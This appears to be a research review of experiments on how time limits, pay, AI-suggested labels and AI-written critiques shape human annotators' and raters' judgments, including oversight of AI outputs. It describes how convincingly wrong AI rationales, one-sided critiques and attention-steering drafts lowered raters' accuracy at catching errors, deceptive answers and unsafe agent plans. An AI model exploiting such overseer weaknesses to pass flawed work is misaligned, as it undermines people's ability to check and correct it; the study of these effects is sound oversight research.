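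In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to label hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, a task that resembles data annotation. People had written all the reviews, so the participants were still not judging AI output. Each participant labelled a review, saw the AI's label, and then kept or changed their first answer. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so they have little basis for judging the AI's advice.

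For a third of the reviews, participants earned the 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they answered within 30 seconds. They finished these reviews in about 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 for the others, so they rushed even though the limit allowed their usual pace. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

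Haduong and Smith used the two reliance measures that take correctness into account. One is how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and the other is how often people who started out right rejected wrong advice. Both fell under time pressure, so hurried people took less of the good advice and more of the bad, much as persuasion theory predicts for people who cannot weigh arguments. The participant's remark fits only the increase in bad advice taken, since someone who simply went with the AI would also have taken more of its good advice.

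Both declines were largest, and statistically significant, in the group that also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith had prompted ChatGPT to justify whichever label the AI had given. One explanation called a review deceptive because it praised the hotel without mentioning any drawbacks, although every review in the study was positive. Without a time limit, people with these explanations did better on both measures than people who saw only a label, but the time limit removed that advantage. This is a reason for caution about showing hurried raters an AI's rationale, but the evidence is thin because each person saw only four reviews with wrong advice under the time limit and was probably right at first on only about two of them.

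In another condition, people lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first judgment, but their accuracy hardly changed, probably because they did not know what to look for.

### How far experts move towards the AI's estimate

Most of these participants were crowdworkers doing an unfamiliar task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still answer after the countdown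 ended.

Let I be an expert's first estimate, A the AI's and F the expert's final one. Reliance is then

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

Reliance measures how far an expert moves from their first answer toward the AI's, from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for copying it. An expert who first answers 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) had reported a rise from 0.49 to 0.55. The two papers should not count as two findings, because they appear to describe the same experiment. The task is the same, and the samples are identical in age, sex and experience.

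Relying more on AI does not necessarily lead to more mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts who had correctly placed an image above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 cases in each condition, with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, 27.8 points against 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a spread of nearly 20 points within each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

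Time pressure on the first estimate could also explain the measured rise in reliance. The countdown applied in the unaided round too, and a hurried first estimate reflects the expert's view less reliably. The final estimate would then tend to be further from the first, and the formula would count the extra distance as reliance even if the expert gave the AI no more weight than before.

In the 2024 paper, Rosbach and colleagues also found that time pressure weakened confirmation bias. Experts were more willing to accept a wrong AI estimate when it was close to their own wrong first estimate, but this link was somewhat weaker under the countdown (a coefficient of 0.56 instead of 0.65). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

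Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a mathematical account of how an AI's answer pulls on a human one. A person choosing between two labels has some evidence from the item, sees the AI's output and starts with some prior expectation. For each of these, take the ratio by which it favours label 1 over label 0. The person chooses label 1 if

(evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ > 1.

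An unbiased person has all three exponents equal to 1. In anchoring, β is greater than 1, so the AI's output counts for more than it should. Suppose the evidence favours label 0 by 4 to 1, the AI's output favours label 1 by 3 to 1, and the prior is neutral. An unbiased person gets ¼ × 3 = 0.75 and correctly chooses label 0. With β at 1.5, the product is about 1.3, so the person sides with the AI.

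The formula also shows how a hurry effect could arise in someone who trusts the AI no more than usual. Suppose β stays at 1, but the hurried person takes in less of the evidence, so α falls to 0.5. Without the AI, the product is 0.5 and the person still chooses correctly. With the AI, it is 1.5 and the person adopts the error. In this case, hurry doesn't change the person's unaided choice, but it does make a wrong draft more dangerous.

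Rastogi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's crowdworking platform to predict students' performance with an AI's help under different time limits. They reasoned that people start from the AI's answer, adjust away from it step by step, and stop when greater accuracy no longer seems worth more time. People who had more time did agree with the AI less often. But agreement is a weak measure here, because it would also fall if extra time simply made people better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

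In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on items where the AI was less confident. Overall performance was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time. The policy helped people disagree with the AI when it was wrong and unsure, if they had information about its confidence. It gives no extra time for the AI's confident errors, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

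### Ten minutes or thirty with a chatbot

A limit of 10 to 60 seconds suits a puzzle or a label. Checking a long answer against its sources is more like the task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). In that study, 393 people received seven documents about a polluted town, some of them unreliable, and wrote an essay on whether the council should accept the polluter's offer. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Graders gave points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their trustworthiness, and deducted points for errors.

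| Average essay score | First third | Throughout | Last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. No single comparison among the 30-minute groups is significant, but the overall change in pattern is (p < 0.001).

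Zhi and colleagues planted no errors in the AI help and saw none in testing, so their experiment on time limits cannot measure over-reliance. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without the chatbot made 2.1 more arguments of their own, and people who got it late made 1.8 more. People who had it throughout made only 0.07 more arguments that the chatbot had not also given them. With 30 minutes, they also remembered less of the documents than people without the chatbot and were worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct against 44%). This fits Chaiken's account of persuasion, in which people can stop thinking once they feel confident, even if they have time left. Giving raters more time may therefore add little independent thought if they see the AI's view from the start.

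### Why the results differ

The table gives the results for wrong advice from the four experiments that report them in comparable detail.

| Experiment | Share of bad advice | Time limit | When people saw the advice | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | About half | 30 seconds, then scored as wrong | If they asked | Followed when consulted: 74.6% to 72.3% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | 20% wrong, 20% second-best | 60 seconds, could overrun | From the start | Adopted: 41% to 59% |
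| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | 20% wrong, 20% second-best | 60 seconds plus 20 to revise, could overrun | After a first answer | Adopted: 36% to 44% |
| Haduong and Smith | Half | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | After a first answer | Fewer held out against it, most clearly with ChatGPT explanations |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half | 10 seconds, could overrun | At least two weeks after a first estimate | Correct judgments overturned: 19 of 280 in both conditions |

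Much of the pattern makes sense if hurried people favour whichever answer is quickest to give. On Shaw and Nave's puzzles, getting the chatbot's answer took several seconds of typing and reading, while a tempting answer of one's own took no extra time. Swaroop's participants who saw the advice first already had the AI's medicine on the screen, whereas working through the rules took most of a minute. People who answer before seeing the advice can finish fastest by keeping their answer. An experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues summarise, supports this last point. Giving people less time to revise a first answer after seeing the advice usually made them rely on the AI less.

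The hotel review results fit less well. Those participants also answered first, yet they gave up more of their correct answers under time limits. They were close to guessing, so they may have had little attachment to their first answers. Research on older kinds of automation had already found effects in both directions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and a 2022 study in which they reduced it.

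Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The pathology experiment found more reliance under time pressure but no increase in overturned judgments, with the same people looking at the same images. If two teams had each published one of these results, the results would seem to contradict each other.

Only Shaw and Nave have accuracy scores on wrong-advice items for both blind and assisted work, with and without a time limit, so only they can estimate the hurry effect itself. Their estimate is close to zero, but it applies to advice that people must ask for. Many annotators instead see the advice on the screen from the start. The best evidence for that setup is the 18-point rise in Swaroop's experiment, but an unknown part of that rise comes from hurry making people worse at the task. A positive hurry effect is therefore plausible when advice is shown from the start, but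 nobody in these experiments measured one.

Two features of real rating work could make the effect larger or smaller. The AI was wrong half the time in the puzzle and hotel-review experiments, and raters whose AI is usually right have more reason to skip checking its answers when they are busy. The time pressure also differs. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each. A rater with a backlog can spend five minutes on a doubtful item and make up the time on the easy ones, which a timer on every item does not allow.

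## What happens when annotators are shown suggested labels

In pre-annotation, an AI proposes a label for every item, and a person accepts or changes it. Several teams have measured how people respond to these suggestions, but none of the studies below compared a short time limit with a longer one, so they cannot show whether hurrying changes the response.

### Agreement with the model's labels

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) followed four policy experts as they analysed interviews about AI policy in India. The annotation work was real, but the experts were not overseeing an AI. Two drew up a list of topics unaided, and two started from GPT-4's list of 22. The unaided pair ended with 27 topics. The aided pair ended with 12, mostly because they merged or deleted GPT-4's topics rather than adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that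 GPT-4 had missed entirely. The experts insisted on keeping one of those five, policing and surveillance, even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews.

Each expert next assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's assignments on the screen and one without. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Kappa averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Among the three experts with usable timings, average speed rose from 96 words a minute to 225, which is about as fast as people normally read.

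But the experts differed a lot. One worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with GPT-4 hardly more than without them (0.62 against 0.60), while another's agreement nearly doubled, from 0.37 to 0.71. There were only four experts, and each had a different transcript in each condition, so it is hard to separate the effect of the suggestions from differences between the people and documents.

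Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "getting back to normal", a reason for a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three ticked it.

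One group worked without suggestions. The others saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three displays: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or highlighting on the answer form. Like Choi's experts, these people did real annotation work with an AI draft, but they were labelling human speech rather than an AI's output. They also had little reason to hurry. They were paid $12 an hour and took an average of 35 minutes on a task with a recommended time of 20 to 30.

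The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave. The ranges cover the three displays.

| Annotators who had to give the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting raised full agreement the most, to 38%. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All three displays fell between 81% and 87% at the majority threshold, so disclosure changed that figure by at most six points. Annotators also rated the suggestions about equally helpful either way. Many who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed where the tags came from.

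Majority voting makes the change look bigger than it was for any one annotator. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of giving a suggested label, a majority will give it 41% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70%, a majority will give it 84% of the time. A shift of roughly 25 points per person could therefore produce the whole jump in the table's first row.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The assisted groups were more confident in their answers. They did no worse on two test questions hidden among the excerpts, but Schroeder and colleagues had chosen those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answer. Doing well on them shows that people were paying attention,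 but is little evidence of how they handled the doubtful labels.

### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones, and a common measure is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the human annotators also gave, with recall, the share of the annotators' labels that the model also gave. For a single label, it works out as

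F1 = 2 × (items both labelled) / (items the model labelled + items the annotators labelled).

Suppose a model applies the label "mistrust" to 20 excerpts, and unaided annotators apply it to 10, including 8 of the model's 20. The F1 score is 16/30, or 0.53. Now suppose the annotators see the model's labels first and accept 8 more of them. They now apply the label to 18 excerpts, 16 of which the model also labelled, so the F1 score rises to 32/38, or 0.84, even though the model's labels are the same.

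In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a list. When they repeated the experiment with suggestions from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Choi and colleagues' data show the same pattern. GPT-4's precision rose from 44% to 71%, and its recall from 58% to 80%, when it was graded against the labels of experts who had seen its assignments. A team that has people review a model's labels and then grades the model against the results will score it much higher than if it had used unaided annotators' labels.

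Suggestions can also change the conclusions drawn from the labels. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone gave data or evidence as a reason for a vaccine decision, making this the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied this motive for second.

Some of this may be people correcting their own omissions rather than giving in to the model. With 20 labels to consider for every excerpt, annotators can easily overlook one. *WhoSaidIt* reports such cases, found when an expert reviewed disagreements between a language model and annotators who had worked through more than 10,000 items. For instance, the model had correctly marked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian, which the annotators had missed.

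Schroeder's experiment cannot fully distinguish annotators who corrected their mistakes from those who simply adopted the suggestions, because its labels have no agreed right answers. Unaided annotators had only low to medium agreement with one another. A useful test would be to score GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen Llama's suggestions. If the suggestions mainly helped people notice what they had missed, GPT-4's score should rise too. If people mostly adopted whatever they saw, it should rise much less, except where the two models gave the same labels. The models did share many labels, with an F1 score of 0.62 against each other, higher than either achieved against unaided people. Both models may have correctly identified things the annotators overlooked, or both may have misapplied the codebook in the same way.

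Some teams are changing their annotation interfaces in response to such findings. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of a single suggestion. Its designers expect this to reduce anchoring.

### Checking an AI's figures against known answers

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Experts had already established the true values. One screen gave a company's indirect emissions for 2020 as 533 "according to the AI" and asked whether this was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on such tables.

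The experiment is close to real oversight because people were checking what they believed was an AI's work. But everyone saw suggestions, so it cannot measure over-reliance without a comparison group that labeled unaided. The researchers also did not vary the time allowed.

The researchers did randomly vary three other things: whether people who marked a figure as wrong had to enter the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether a bonus was offered. They then scored everyone on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

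Having to type in a correction made people mark fewer figures as wrong. They let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement than without it (68% against 66%), but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. People may have accepted some wrong figures to avoid the extra work of typing a correction, and those who looked for a better figure may have discovered that the AI's was right.

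The balance between these two effects depends on how often the AI is wrong. Here it was wrong on more than half of the scored figures. If it were wrong on one in twenty, the requirement would probably raise overall accuracy while still letting more of the AI's errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags.

Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no noticeable difference to how careful or trusting people were later. Early mistakes can only damage trust in the AI if people notice them. Beck and colleagues also suggest that annotators may already have had firm views about AI, or may have judged each table afresh.

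The bonus made no real difference either. It paid 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of annotators, on top of a £1.95 fee, so an average annotator could expect to gain less than 8 pence. By contrast, the incentives that helped Shaw and Nave's participants paid for every right answer and came with feedback.

Annotators' attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, although they also rejected fewer correct figures. People who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable respondents, which is a little worrying because they are the sort of annotators a project would normally get.

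This doesn't mean developers should hire sceptics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The high error rate also favoured people inclined to reject the AI's answers. With an AI that is nearly always right, sceptics might lose more accuracy by rejecting correct answers than they gain by catching mistakes.

Annotators caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, for instance by confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a real figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A figure that breaks a rule can match the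 table exactly, so comparing the numbers doesn't help.

Deference to the AI can't fully explain that 31%. On a table from BlackBerry, the suggestion was correct, but seeing why required knowing about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of annotators accepted it. People who don't understand a rule may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and without a comparison group that didn't see the AI's suggestions, there is no way to tell how much those suggestions added to the problem.

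Beck and colleagues also recorded how long people took, and their two analyses of time and accuracy gave different results. Across annotators, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But in a regression that sorted people into four groups by time spent and adjusted for their other characteristics, slower people were more accurate. They let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures. Nobody told the annotators to work quickly or slowly, and the slower ones may have been more careful, less sure of themselves or distracted, so neither analysis shows how a deadline would affect accuracy. People also spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a project could not use slow responses to find the AI's errors.

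### Pay and reputation

Many annotators earn money by the item, which gives them a reason to hurry even without a strict deadline. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model the trade-off between effort and reward for such a person, taking into account how accurate the person would be alone. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right unaided. The person earns a reward γ for a correct label, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to work out an answer. Accepting the AI's label pays at least as well whenever

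P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose an annotator earns 6 pence for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny to them. The effort is then worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being right by more than about 17 percentage points. An annotator who would be right 90% of the time therefore does better by accepting the label of an AI that is right 75% of the time, even if they know both figures.

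In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. Each person saw the AI's label and its confidence, and either accepted the label or went to another screen to choose from 16 categories. The experiment combined AI suggestions with a time limit on an ordinary labelling task, but the limit was the same for everyone, so it did not test the effect of having less time.

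People who earned 6 pence for every correct label accepted the AI's label outright 50.5% of the time. Another group earned 3 pence for a correct label and 3 pence more if they had worked it out themselves, and they accepted the AI's label 13% of the time. A third group could earn a 6 pence bonus for working out the answer, but only on images where the AI had low confidence, and they accepted the AI's label 20% of the time.

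These figures overstate how independent people became. Under the flat bonus, people chose to work out an answer and then gave the AI's label anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Holstein and colleagues see this as gaming the system, and some participants admitted to it. But part of the increase could be honest, since people who work through more of the easy images will often reach the same answer as the AI.

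Accuracy was 64.3% with ordinary pay, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably with 60 people per group. The targeted bonus seemed to help more on images where people tend to do better than the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. Developers would want this improvement, but it also needs a larger test.

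Experienced annotators can also adopt too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers who had done data annotation or similar work to sort blurred images. They answered first, then saw the AI's label, which they knew was right 85% of the time. They had no experimental time limit and were judging photographs rather than an AI's output. Their first answers were right about 55% of the time. Switching to the AI's label on some images raised this to 79%, still below the AI's 85%. The images have known answers, which show that most of these switches corrected mistakes.

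That result comes from workers who knew that the person evaluating them for further work would see only their accuracy. A second group knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. When they disagreed with the AI, workers in this group switched 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the first group, and their final accuracy was lower, at 76%. They seem to have worried about looking unsure of their own judgment. The worry had some basis, since some of them later rated other workers and gave lower ratings to those who switched often, even at the same level of accuracy. A manager who monitors agreement with the AI to catch careless reviewers could push good ones into rejecting correct labels.

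### Which labels are most exposed

Ambiguous labels leave the most room for an AI to change the result. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on education data, distinguishes labels that take little interpretation from those that take a lot. Anyone can check whether a tutor said a student's name, but it is much harder to judge whether a ten-second pause shows deep thought or distraction, and competent people may reasonably disagree.

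Schroeder's results for individual labels fit this distinction. On the seven labels where GPT-4 had agreed least with unaided annotators (F1 scores below 0.4), its score rose by an average of 0.43 when annotators saw its suggestions. The score for trust in community organisations, for example, rose from 0.28 to 0.82. On the five labels where it had agreed most (above 0.6), the average rise was 0.18. In both groups, though, the suggestions closed about 60% of the gap between the original score and a perfect 1. The low-agreement labels seem to have changed more because annotators and GPT-4 had disagreed more to begin with, not because annotators were more deferential on them.

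High agreement among annotators who saw the same suggested labels doesn't show that their labels are correct. Thomas and colleagues point out that annotators can agree closely while sharing the same misconception. A suggestion shown to all of them is an obvious source of one. In Schroeder's experiment, unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose almost fivefold when the form highlighted them.

Even when a technical rule determines the right label, a wrong suggestion can look plausible to someone who has not understood the rule. Beck's annotators missed more than two-thirds of such errors, and offering a bonus did not improve their accuracy. Better training or specialist reviewers would probably help more, because reviewers need to understand the rule to spot the error.

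People are more likely to leave an error alone when fixing it takes extra work. In Holstein's model, rejecting a suggestion takes more work when the person has to type a replacement, while accepting it stays as easy as before. A rating form creates the same imbalance if it requires a written reason only from people who disagree with the AI.

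## How AI-written critiques move a rater's judgment

A suggested label shows an annotator only the AI's conclusion, while a critique also gives reasons for it and points to particular places in the work. The reasons and the choice of places can each change a rating, and one can be flawed even when the other is sound.

Suppose an AI has summarised a twelve-page lease for a tenant, and a rater has to score the summary's accuracy from 1 to 7. The summary gives the deposit as £1,200 instead of £1,250, and the notice period as one month instead of three. An AI critique points out the deposit error and adds that the summary is clear and well organised. The rater checks the deposit clause, confirms the error and gives the summary a 5.

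The critique gave the rater a reason to score leniently by describing the error as a small slip in a good summary. It also directed the rater to the deposit clause, and a rater who finds an error there may never read the notice clause. Checking the critique's claims would not have helped, because they were all true.

Suppose 100 raters work unaided, and 40 find the deposit error and 50 find the notice error. Another 100 see the critique, and 95 find the deposit error but only 20 find the notice error. The total number of errors found rises from 90 to 115, but 30 fewer raters catch the notice error, which could cost the tenant two months' rent. Sorting items by whether the AI's verdict was right would not reveal this drop, so a study of critiques needs to score each flaw separately and compare assisted and unaided raters on the flaws the critique left out.

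None of the experiments below compared shorter and longer time limits, so they cannot show whether hurry strengthens either effect.

### Arguments that add no evidence

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied how arguments affect people's judgments on commonsense questions, which people hardly need an AI's help to answer. They took 100 questions from two benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. For each of the 200 pairs, GPT-4o wrote up to two sentences arguing that the answer was plausible and up to two arguing that it wasn't. Its instructions were to defend the assigned side "no matter what".

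Five people rated each pair with the argument for, five with the argument against, and five with both, giving 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). An AI drafted the arguments, but the answers came from the benchmarks, so the raters were not overseeing an AI's work.

| Average rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, correct answers | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
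| Social IQa, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating by an average of 0.94 points on Social IQa and 0.76 on CommonsenseQA. Correct answers lost more than a point on both. In one question, Riley puts a blanket over their arms to keep warm. The correct answer for what Riley needed to do first is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's critique was that Riley evidently had the blanket already, and the answer's average rating fell by 3.2 points.

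The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of these differences may reflect a different set of raters. But the direction of the argument clearly mattered, because the ratings with arguments for and against both came from the new experiment, and they differ by 1.05 points on Social IQa and 0.77 on CommonsenseQA.

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but slightly lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt that something is obvious when someone argues for it. The effect of arguments in favour is less certain than that of arguments against, because it depends entirely on the comparison with the older ratings.

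Showing raters both arguments, as in a one-turn debate, reduced the average shift to between 0.3 and 0.5 points, but raters were still worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than they were without arguments. On Social IQa, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers was 1.77 points without arguments and 0.97 with both, about as small as with one argument alone. On CommonsenseQA, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.46.

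Palta and colleagues note that the arguments add no evidence and only describe circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely. A rater who had overlooked such a circumstance could still learn from the reminder. But GPT-4o argued for and against every answer, right or wrong, so raters could not infer from the side it took whether an answer was correct, yet the arguments still shifted their judgments.

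Factual claims allow a clearer test because they have known answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either a language model's explanations or search results. People given explanations worked faster than those given search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. The experiment measured how fast people worked but did not compare time limits, and the claims did not come from an AI.

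### Flaws that raters would have missed

GPT-4o had to argue against correct answers as well as wrong ones. A critic meant to find real flaws can do much better. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries that each covered one aspect of a long passage. Labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight AI critiques, each with the AI's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt a critique with a click.

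An AI had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labelers had a real oversight task that included AI drafts, but they had no time limit. They were instructed to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

Labelers found the flaw hidden in a misleading summary 45% of the time with AI-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had written the summaries also judged whether each of the labelers' criticisms was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted labelers and 73% from unassisted ones, so the AI's help did not noticeably make the criticisms less accurate. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with AI help.

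Those figures imply that invalid criticisms also became more common, rising from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. The check also covered only summaries with a known flaw, where a rater who believes criticism will often be right. On ordinary AI-written summaries, labelers found fault with 78% when assisted and 54% when not, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with assistance. Real flaws probably explain much of that fall. But the AI had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, and we can't tell from these ratings how much of the fall came from criticism it produced only because it had to. Testing summaries known to be sound would settle this, because their ratings should not fall at all.

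McAleese and colleagues later applied the approach to code with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's programs. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors people preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs. They must therefore have rejected some of its false claims rather than simply deferring to it. This was again a real oversight task with an AI draft, but the team did not compare time limits.

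Another argument for critiques is that people miss a lot without them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. GPT-4 could identify some such flaws. When the AAAI-26 conference supplied AI reviews alongside human ones, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). This suggests that experts found substance in the AI reviews, but it is not evidence that the reviews led to better judgments.

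Results on harder oversight tasks are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on realistic oversight tasks, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. These AI drafts were not critiques in the strict sense, and the researchers recorded how long raters took but did not vary the time allowed.

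Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters on each item. Where Sonnet was wrong, these answers were 36.7% accurate without help and 20.6% accurate with it. Where Sonnet was right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the gain nearly offset the harm, and overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. Raters' accuracy in recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%.

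When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying models and 16% on one about values. The list was in random order and didn't show Sonnet's ranking, so raters can't have been following it. Either the rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing, or that answer would have appealed to people even without a rationale.

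Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they do not establish that the help caused the change. On two sets of factual questions, the assistant also lacked the web search that the benchmarked model had. Raters' accuracy fell by 26 points on one of those sets, and better information might have prevented some of that loss.

The contrast with the OpenAI results may also reflect what the raters knew. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses earlier data that had made simple oversight methods look promising, and finds that evaluators probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. A rater with such knowledge can reject a bad critique, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

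### Where reviewers look

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that respondents to the AAAI-26 survey also complained that AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues. The critique of the lease summary has the same fault, and the best evidence of how this affects a reviewer comes from software.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. Each developer reviewed up to three programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review but presented it as automatically generated.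 Code review closely resembles the checking that overseers do, although people had written most of these programs. The experiment recorded how long developers took but did not compare different time limits.

| Average per review | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues from it that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

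Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review listed 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for people working alone, but only about 4.7 of the 11.8 were their own additions. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted issues, even though GPT-4's reviews had already named 42% on average.

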